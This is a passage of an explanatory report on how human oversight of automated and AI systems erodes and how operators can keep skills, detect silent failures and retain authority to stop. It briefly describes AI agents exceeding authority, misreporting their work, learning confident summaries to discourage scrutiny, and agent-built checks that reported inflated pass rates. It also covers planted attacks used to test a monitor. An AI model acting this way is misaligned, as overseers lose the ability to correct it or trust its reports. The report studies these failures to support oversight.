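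- **Knowledge of how the process behaves.** People retrieve this knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they acquire it mostly by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute.
- **A picture of what is happening now.** Workers on manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such picture.

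Practice can maintain the first two but not the third. For example, a pilot who flew by hand yesterday still has to find out where the aircraft is now.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once run them manually, and later recruits would not have that experience. Until the operators who had learned by hand retired, it could seem that a plant's staff needed no manual practice.

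The paper is an argument with little data of its own, but researchers can test its two main predictions: people who only watch should notice and handle faults worse than people in control, and skills should fade when a machine takes over the work.

### What happens to people who only watch

Psychologists call the first of these effects the out-of-the-loop problem. In an early experiment, the engineer Laurence Young had some people steer a moving display while others watched it, then suddenly changed how the controls behaved. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) reports that the watchers took two to five times as long to notice. People in control have extra information because they can feel their own hands working differently.

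Another early study found the opposite. Ephrath had people either fly or monitor a simulated landing, and those monitoring noticed more of the faults, and sooner. Ephrath thought flying left people too busy to look for faults.

Wickens and Kessel tested this with five students, who followed a moving target with a joystick in some trials and watched an autopilot do it in others. When in control, the students responded to changes faster but caught only about half of them, compared with about 70% when they watched. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms when in control, and after accounting for this, the researchers judged them only slightly less accurate than when they watched.

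The result was clearer when Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, split 18 students into separate groups so that nobody learned both roles at once. Students who steered were now both faster and more accurate than those who watched. Students who switched to watching after three days of steering did better over the next three days than students who had watched all along. Watching first gave students no lasting advantage when they began to steer.

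So people whose only job is to supervise may still need to practice the work itself. The experiment was small, and its faults were sudden changes in a joystick, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a power station or an AI agent.

How people share a task with a machine also affects how well they recover when it fails. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students remove moving targets from a screen at ten levels of automation. At random moments the automation failed and the student had to work alone for a minute. Students who had been queuing targets for the computer to process recovered more slowly, apparently because they were thinking about future targets and overlooked the failure. Students who had carried out each step themselves recovered better.

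However, students understood the state of the task better at some levels of automation where the computer chose the strategy, probably because they had more time to look around. Giving people extra manual work to keep them alert could therefore overload them.

Automation can also hide a growing fault. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the crew didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor the process for unusual changes, and that their failures be obvious.

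### Which flying skills fade

These experiments lasted minutes or days, so they measured lost attention more than lost skill. Airline pilots offer better evidence of lost skill, because many have relied on automation for most of their careers.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. None practised navigating by radio beacon, which a flight computer has replaced.

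Their hands had held up fairly well. Thinking about where the aircraft was and what came next caused much more trouble:

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Follow the descent path to the runway by hand | 2 |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
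| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the whole navigation test without an error. The pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but the serious errors came when they failed to check the chart, work out their position and prepare for the next step, all of which the flight computer normally does for them.

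Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings. When one altimeter gave a false reading, every pilot said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times. Blocked airspeed sensors also preceded the crash of Air France Flight 447.

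An older experiment showed a similar split between manual skills and thinking. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees had kept most of their control skills but forgotten many of the procedures.

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots before, so they can't show how much skill each had lost. Some of the errors may come from weak training or unfamiliar equipment. The researchers also asked pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in those errors between pilots. This is a correlation in a small group, and pilots with weaker skills may daydream more. If the link is causal, pilots could preserve some skill without any manual flying by closely following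 what the computer does.

Ordinary refresher training may not be enough. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better on the failures than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely reported evidence that using AI makes people worse at working without it comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Their equipment switched the system on for some days and off for others.

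*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors were exposed to it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
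| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The AI-assisted rate was also below the original unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. If the decline is real, a trial that compares days with and without AI could exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors have become worse at working without it.

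The main criticism is that the study was observational. It included no similar centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The Decoder also noted that the study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors.

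Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the decline may have mainly affected less dangerous growths.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience probably don't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have paid less attention on days without AI, and that could be much easier to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that over-reliance made doctors less motivated and focused, and they call for randomised trials.

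One centre in Japan put detection software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, but its researchers found no evidence of deskilling. In February 2026 they defended that result but agreed that only large, long-term studies could settle the question. Their study was also observational and covered a single centre, so it remains unclear whether the Polish decline is typical.

### Programmers who learn with AI

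Programmers face the problem that Bainbridge expected for later generations, because many now learn new tools with an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help, then quizzed everyone without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

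This was a randomised experiment, so it is better evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show what happens to an expert over several years. Some people in the AI group asked for explanations and learned more than those who had the AI write everything, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

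Experienced programmers can lose touch with their work in another way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on developers who supervise coding agents. The developers often assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became distant from the code and found even simple problems hard to fix. Such a programmer may still be able to write good code, but has no mental picture of this particular program.

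### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers. Control-room staff could not rely on the computers that normally operated the substations, so the companies had to find out whether they could still work without their automation.

The companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. Power returned within about one to six hours. The SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, described the recovery in a 2016 analysis.

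The crews could do this because the breakers had local hand controls that worked without the control room. The companies also had enough people who knew the substations and the safe order for switching equipment on, and vehicles to get them there. If a modernisation programme had removed the hand controls, even better-trained staff couldn't have restored power so quickly. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American grid control systems lacked this kind of manual backup.

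The number of crews matters as much as their skill. Suppose an attack opens the breakers at 30 substations and a crew needs half an hour for each, including the drive. Six crews would finish in two and a half hours, while two equally skilled crews would need seven and a half.

Power was soon restored, but the companies still had to repair their remote control systems. Zetter reported that more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff still had to operate some breakers by hand. A fallback may therefore have to last for months, with enough staff to cover nights, illness and holidays.

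Ukraine's success is weak evidence about highly automated operators elsewhere. Its crews hadn't gone decades without operating a breaker by hand, and the companies still had a manual system to fall back on.

### What Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. They also describe a feedback loop. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train agents to win approval, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

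Their paper, from August 2026, is a position paper that collects proposals from other fields and reports no trials of its own. The evidence for the proposals varies a lot:

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Have people record their own answer before they see the AI's | Experiments found less over-reliance on wrong advice, but sometimes more stubbornness |
| Have people regularly do the work without AI | The joystick experiment supports it indirectly |
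| Rotate people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | The paper cites no trial with AI agents |
| Enforce breaks and split long jobs into shifts | Attention to rare events fades within about half an hour, but nobody knows the best schedule for supervising agents |
| Plant known errors to see whether people catch them | Airports do this with baggage screeners, but it is unclear whether it would preserve skill at supervising agents |
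| Check whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise | A new idea that nobody has tested |
| Check whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | A new idea that nobody has tested |

The paper also recommends changing the job itself. Supervisors should have the expertise to judge the work, should not benefit from approving it, and should not have targets that penalize them for taking time. These changes don't depend on a tired person making an extra effort, which is an advantage when approval fatigue is part of the problem.

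Planting errors to keep people alert makes a machine appear to fail more often, and Bainbridge noticed that people may then stop trusting it. Telling people about each planted error soon afterwards would reduce this risk. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could misuse the results to judge staff, who would then learn to spot the tests and neglect everything else.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while its supervisor tries to keep up. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The paper's slogan is also stronger than its evidence supports, since much of that evidence is about people using AI for their own work rather than supervising it.

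### Choosing how to keep skills alive

An operator has four main ways to maintain its fallback, and they preserve different things. Suppose the insurer still employs its 12 handlers, mostly to review the agent's work and talk to customers. Each works 220 days a year and could settle 24 claims a day by hand:

| Choice | Staff time per year | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work: everyone settles real claims one day a fortnight | 264 days | Routine skill in all 12, and familiarity with current claims | Rare emergencies |
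| Simulator: everyone spends one day a quarter on invented or past cases | 48 days, plus the cost of building the cases | Diagnosis of rare and dangerous faults | Familiarity with current claims |
| Rotation: two people at a time work by hand for a month | 440 days | Deeper practice, and several people who know the current work | Recent practice for those whose turn was months ago |
| Expert reserve: three people always work by hand | 660 days | Deep expertise that is ready at any time | Capacity, since three people can settle only 72 of the 288 daily claims |

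Only part of the staff time is an extra cost, because everyone except those on the simulator settles real claims. Scheduled work alone would settle 6,336 claims a year. It also produces a record of how long each claim takes without the agent.

A rotation that gives each handler two months a year would leave five months between turns. Mengelkoch's trainees had forgotten many procedures after four months. Shorter, more frequent turns would probably preserve more skill for the same staff time, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift.

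Practising on the live system isn't always safe. A power company can't cut off a town to train its staff, so it needs a simulator. The simulator needn't be expensive, since Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach how a process generally behaves. Only training for fast, precise reactions requires an accurate copy of the controls. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so trainers should vary the problems and teach people how to investigate, instead of drilling the same responses.

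For the insurer, one manual day a fortnight and one simulator day a quarter would keep all 12 people in practice. This would take 312 staff days, less than half the cost of the expert reserve. A small reserve makes more sense where the work takes years to learn and a few people can do enough of it to prevent serious harm. For instance, a bank might keep three engineers who understand its old payment system if they could keep wage and benefit payments going while everything else waited.

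None of these choices helps if a fault does its damage in seconds. For such cases, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic and reliable, or not building the system if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If people have minutes to respond, they may need to have rehearsed a few actions, such as slowing a process down, that give them time to work out what is happening before they take full control.

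The insurer also has to include new recruits in the manual work. They will need more of it than their colleagues because they are learning the skill, not just maintaining it. If the agent takes all the simple claims, beginners will have only the hard ones to learn on, so the insurer should reserve some simple claims for them, such as those for burst pipes and stolen bicycles.

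## Detecting that control is being lost

An insurer that schedules days for its claims handlers to settle claims manually may cancel a few in a busy month and never restart them. The automated agent keeps settling claims, so nothing looks wrong. Alarms can stop working, yet operators often take a lack of alarms or complaints as a sign that they are in control.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada, according to CBS News. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local power company, had failed nearly two hours before the blackout spread, and for most of that time the control-room staff didn't know. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

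| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly shut off; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it, and the operator dismisses the call |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over the stalled program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and shuts off |
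| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it, but the alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and shut off |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:06 | Another major line shuts off, and the blackout begins to spread beyond the area |

The rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting accurate readings, which the operators could have checked by hand if they had known to. Several charts in the control room continued to scroll while their pens drew flat lines at the last reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. Callers from a nuclear plant, neighbouring companies and FirstEnergy's own field staff reported problems on the grid. The operators discounted much of this because their screens showed nothing wrong.

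The computer staff had received automatic messages about the failed servers but didn't tell the control room. After the restart, they also didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again. When they learned at 15:42 that alarms were still not arriving, they discussed a full restart with the operators, who thought the grid was too precarious to risk losing more of their tools during the restart. A full restart would probably have been much less risky at 14:15.

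MISO, the organisation that monitored the wider region's grid, also had an incomplete view of it. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the grid's state to fix a fault, then forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. The program was not fully back in service until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout spread.

FirstEnergy had no way to detect a failed alarm system, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected a problem, though on a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time. Working alarms would not have kept trees away from the power lines, but they would have given the operators about an hour to respond between the first line failure and the point when the blackout became very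 hard to stop.

### Making silence informative

Silence is useful evidence only if the operator knows how much noise to expect. Suppose FirstEnergy normally received 60 routine alarms in 90 minutes, or one every 90 seconds on average. If alarms arrive independently, the chance of receiving none for t minutes is

P(silence) = e^(−t/1.5).

The formula gives a chance of about one in 22,000 that 15 minutes will pass without an alarm. A timer that warned staff after 15 minutes without an alarm would have gone off at 14:29, 36 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, so long silences are more common than the formula gives, and an operator should set the timer using its own alarm records.

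A scheduled test alarm is more reliable. The system can send a harmless alarm every few minutes through the same route as a real one, and a separate device can alert someone if the test alarm doesn't arrive. The device needs to be separate because a stalled alarm program can't report that it has stalled.

AI agents can create the same problem in new software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal software training. One audit stopped running without producing an error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never start and 78 of the other 80 pass, this method gives a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78% of the checks passed.

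Some of the platform's backup monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that the resulting backup was usable. The most harmful monitor wrongly classified long jobs as failures and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair that disrupted the service. The operator learned to recreate faults to see whether the tests detected them. This is one case, and the operator helped design the checks, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. It does show that a report can easily look healthy because part of it is missing.

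### A warning sign for each condition

An operator can look for trouble in each of the five conditions for a successful intervention before an emergency tests them all at once.

Unread alerts are the obvious sign that staff aren't noticing problems, as with the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff didn't review. But many unread alerts may be trivial, so a better measure is how often someone responds to a test alarm within the time the operator has allowed for detection. If staff receive 1,000 alerts a week and only three need action, the operator should cut the number of alerts before blaming the staff.

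Complaints from users are an even weaker guide. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents violate expectations, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. The users judged the more severe failures harder to notice. These are perceptions rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that an operator who waits for complaints will hear mostly about milder failures.

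**Understanding.** An operator is losing its understanding of a system when nobody can explain the system's decisions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how often coding agents ask for help, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code. To measure this loss, the insurer could pick ten settled claims at random each month and ask the handler responsible for each one why the agent paid that amount and what fact would have changed it. The handler should answer using the claim file but not the agent, which can produce a plausible explanation even if the handler doesn't understand the decision.

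This may get harder as agents make more decisions. Shu and Wei set an upper limit on how well anyone can trace an action back to a human decision-maker:

T ≤ β/(1 + γE).

Here T is traceability, β and γ are positive constants, and E combines the number of AI decisions, their impact and how widely they spread. When E is already large, doubling it roughly halves the limit. The formula rests on the assumption that AI decisions multiply the paths leading to each action, but the paper gives no measurements to support this. An insurer that recorded who set each rule might keep its decisions traceable even as their number grew.

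The time available to intervene can shrink while staff respond as quickly as ever. The pumping station's engineer needed 55 of the 60 minutes available. Suppose residents pave over more gardens each year, so that the water reaching the station in heavy rain increases by 3% a year. After three years, the time available is 60/1.03³, or 54.9 minutes, and the engineer arrives just too late. The operator should therefore track the time available divided by the time needed, which in this case falls from 1.09 to just below 1.

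An irreversible action has to be stopped before it happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones. The operator should count these separately, because an average across all actions would hide an increase in them.

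The date when a stop mechanism was last tested can be misleading, because the system may have changed since then. A mechanism that worked in January may not cover a bank account that the agent gained access to in March. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked several times before it failed on a type of rule that nobody had tried it on. A useful measure is the number of accounts, tools and connections the system has gained since someone last tested the whole mechanism.

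**Acceptable delay.** The last sign is a fallback that no one would be willing to use. Suppose the insurer's agent settles 1,000 claims a day and the handlers can still settle 288. Switching the agent off for five working days would leave 3,560 claims waiting. The insurer can ask the manager who controls the budget to agree in writing, in advance, to accept that delay if a fault is suspected. If the manager would want proof of a disaster first, the fallback is of little use for investigating a suspicion. FirstEnergy's operators faced a similar choice about the full restart, but had much less time to decide.

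### How people hand control to coding agents

Usage records from coding agents show some of these changes as they happen. In a study of how people supervise Claude Code, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts.

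The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and people had returned to smaller tasks after the holidays.

Another measure is how often users let agents act without asking permission. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python code.

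These figures measure different things. A user can start a session with checks off and turn them on later, while a standing rule may go unused for months. Claude Code also asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so new users who had never opened the settings would have looked more cautious than they were.

An automated check has since become the default, so the rate of automatic approval is now a less useful warning sign. Any later rise will partly reflect Anthropic's choice rather than its users'. Cursor, another coding tool, also has a mode with an automated check, which interrupts only about 7% of chats. When a tool rarely asks for approval, the approvals people give are weak evidence of how closely they are watching.

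### Eroding oversight or better-aimed oversight

Anthropic interprets its February data as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Under this interpretation, people focus their attention better and the user remains in control.

Some of the company's later research fits this interpretation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate how well people understood their tasks in about 400,000 sessions. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. People also made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, which is how most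 managers delegate. However, the ratings measured knowledge of the task rather than experience with the agent, and the model based them partly on what users asked the agent to verify.

The other reading is that people are paying less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without looking closely, and so did developers who knew of security incidents. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits, though people seldom exaggerate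 their carelessness.

Interruptions are also a doubtful measure of vigilance. In Anthropic's breakdown, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have stopped using it.

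The two averages don't show whether people interrupt the sessions they let run automatically. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run automatically and every session has the same number of turns. Users would interrupt 9% of turns on average if they interrupted 5% in manual sessions and 15% in automatic ones, or if they interrupted 15% in manual sessions and none in automatic ones.

More detailed records could distinguish the two readings:

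| What to check | Better-aimed oversight | Eroding oversight |
|---|---|---|
| When people interrupt automatic sessions | Often just before a risky action | Rarely, or mostly when the agent is slow |
| Standing permissions | Narrow, covering harmless commands | Broad, and seldom withdrawn |
| The same users as they gain experience | Catch more of the dangerous actions | Catch fewer |
| Serious harm per 1,000 similar tasks | Steady or falling | Rising |

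The June settings data apply to the second row and point to erosion. Someone who had thought about which commands were safe would be unlikely to allow every Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. Some of these users may work in isolated test environments where an agent can do little damage, but the settings alone don't show how many.

Each reading could be right about different people. Wu and colleagues found that agents' autonomy varied more by developer than by activity. An operator should therefore look at each supervisor's record, because a few careful people can make a mostly careless team's average look acceptable.

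### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many operators track how often people override a system. If reviewers never refuse a good proposal, the override rate is

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught.

Very different situations can produce the same rate. In each row of this table, the reviewer overrides 20 proposals out of 1,000:

| Errors per 1,000 proposals | Share of errors caught | Overrides | Errors approved |
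|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |

A change in the refusal rate is just as ambiguous. A fall from 4% to 2% could mean that the agent makes half as many errors or that its reviewers catch half as many. A rise could mean that reviewers have become more careful or that the agent has become worse. It could also mean that managers have started rewarding refusals, so reviewers refuse good proposals to meet a target.

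Approvals are an unreliable record of what people wanted. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. They also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overreached. A log would list those approved actions as authorised.

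### What planted errors can show

An operator can resolve the ambiguity by planting errors it already knows about. Suppose the insurer plants 20 bad claims among those its staff review, and the staff catch 16, or 80%. If they also catch eight real errors in the same period, the best estimate is that there were ten real errors (8/0.8 = 10) and two got through. But because 20 is a small sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the number that got through could be anywhere from none to about six.

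Even a perfect score leaves a good deal of doubt. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
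| 300 | 1% |

A reviewer who catches all 20 planted claims could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%. If the reviewer misses one, the limit rises to about 22%. The test is therefore much better at exposing bad review than at proving good review. If a reviewer catches only three of the 20, the insurer can tell there is a problem without planting more claims.

Getting a large enough sample takes time. If a reviewer examines 12 claims a day and the insurer plants one bad claim a week, collecting 20 takes 20 weeks. Planting one every day would take only four weeks, but then at least one claim in 12 would be bad. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the result would overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

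The insurer could reach 20 test results sooner by pooling several reviewers, but it might miss an individual problem. If 11 of 12 reviewers catch everything and the twelfth catches nothing, the pooled rate is still 92%. The pooled rate measures the team's performance, but the insurer still needs enough tests of each person to find someone who has stopped checking.

Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes that would do the most damage. A claim with a misspelt name tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention. A well-written claim for flood damage at an address on top of a hill might be a better test. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a type of failure considered it easier to notice, so showing reviewers each planted error afterwards may also help train them.

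The insurer must make sure that missing a planted claim does no harm, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. It could use a fictitious customer whose account the bank will refuse to pay.

Operators can test automated checks in the same way, and much faster. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to plant synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened its check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept one set of attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't tailor the check to them. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. An insurer could likewise have someone outside the claims department write its planted claims and keep them secret from the staff and the agent's supplier.

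### When to act on the signs

The signs are worth reviewing together because small declines compound. If each of the five conditions slips from 95% to 90%, an intervention's chance of success falls from about 77% to 59%, though no single decline looks alarming. Someone who doesn't benefit from the automation should collect the measures, since a manager whose bonus depends on the savings has a reason to judge the results acceptable.

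The table gives thresholds the insurer might start with. Those marked "judgement" are not based on any study, and another operator might reasonably choose stricter or looser ones. The others follow from arithmetic or from the condition's definition.

| Condition | Warning sign | Measure | Act when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Alerts go unread | Test alarms answered in time, and planted errors caught | Staff miss one test alarm, or two of 20 planted errors (judgement) | Repair the alarm route, remove useless alerts and give reviewers fewer cases |
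| Someone understands | No one can explain decisions | Ten random decisions a month, which staff explain without the agent | Staff can't explain two of the ten (judgement) | Return that type of work to people until they can explain it |
| There is time to act | The margin shrinks | Time available divided by the time a slow response needs | The ratio falls below 1.5 (judgement), or below 1 (arithmetic) | Slow the system down, lower its limits or add an automatic stop |
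| The stop works | No one has tested the stop on the current system | Accounts, tools and connections added since the last full test | The system gains any new access (meaning of the condition), or three months pass (judgement) | Suspend the new access until the stop passes a full test |
| The cost is bearable | No one would pay to use the fallback | Cost of a week without the system, against what the budget holder will approve in writing | The cost exceeds the approved amount (arithmetic) | Enlarge the fallback or delegate less work |

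## Assigning the authority to stop, rehearsing it, and taking control back

When a warning sign crosses its threshold, someone still has to stop the system, and people often hesitate even when the stop mechanism works. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea caught fire, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, and the pressure helped feed the fire. Claymore's manager could have stopped production but kept it going for about an hour. Stopping sooner might not have saved Piper Alpha, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the managers had been reluctant to take responsibility for a shutdown.

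### Who pays for stopping

Hesitation can be a sensible response to bad incentives. Suppose an operator sees signs of a fault that has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 500, and shutting the system down would cost 8. The expected loss from carrying on is

0.02 × 500 = 10,

so stopping is right. But suppose the operator pays the whole cost of the shutdown and only a tenth of any loss, because the rest falls on customers and the public. Its own expected loss from carrying on is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so it saves 7 by leaving the system running.

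If C is the cost of stopping, L is the loss and s is the operator's share of that loss, the operator gains by stopping only when the probability of the loss is above

C/(sL).

An operator that bore the whole loss would stop at any probability above 8/500, or 1.6%. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, it waits until the probability passes 8/50, or 16%. Between those two probabilities, it keeps running a system that it ought to stop.

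Making the operator liable for more of the loss helps less than one might expect, and sharing the cost of the shutdown can work better:

| Change | Operator's cost of stopping | Operator's expected loss from carrying on | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | No |
| It becomes liable for half of the loss | 8 | 5 | No |
| It becomes liable for the whole loss | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Someone else pays 90% of the shutdown cost | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
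| Someone else pays the whole shutdown cost | 0 | 1 | Yes, but it would also stop for trivial risks |

The same problem exists inside an organisation. A manager who stops an AI agent has to explain the delayed claims but can't show that the stop prevented a disaster. If each warning has a 2% chance of being serious, a manager who stops the system ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never having prevented anything. Those stops are still correct, because on average the ten save 100 and cost 80, but the manager's record will probably look like ten false alarms.

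### A name, a trigger and a deputy

The insurer in the earlier examples could start by naming one person who must decide whether to stop the agent. If four managers can each stop it, each may assume that another knows more about the problem. Other staff can keep the power to stop it. At Toyota's factories, any worker can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the production line halts if they can't fix the problem in time.

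That person also needs a deputy. If the head of claims answers the phone within five minutes 90% of the time, adding an equally reachable deputy raises the chance of reaching at least one of them to 99%, provided their absences are independent. They aren't if both attend the same Monday meeting. The deputy's authority should begin automatically after five minutes without an answer, because having to ask whether to take over would lose more time.

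Written triggers tell staff when to stop an automated system, which Knight Capital's technology staff didn't know. An insurer whose AI agent pays claims might require a stop if the agent pays an account that isn't on the customer's policy, or if the agent's records don't match the bank's. Once a trigger is met, a manager has to justify carrying on rather than stopping, so doing nothing is no longer the safest choice for someone worried about their job. Triggers only cover faults that somebody has imagined, so staff also need permission to stop the agent when something merely looks wrong.

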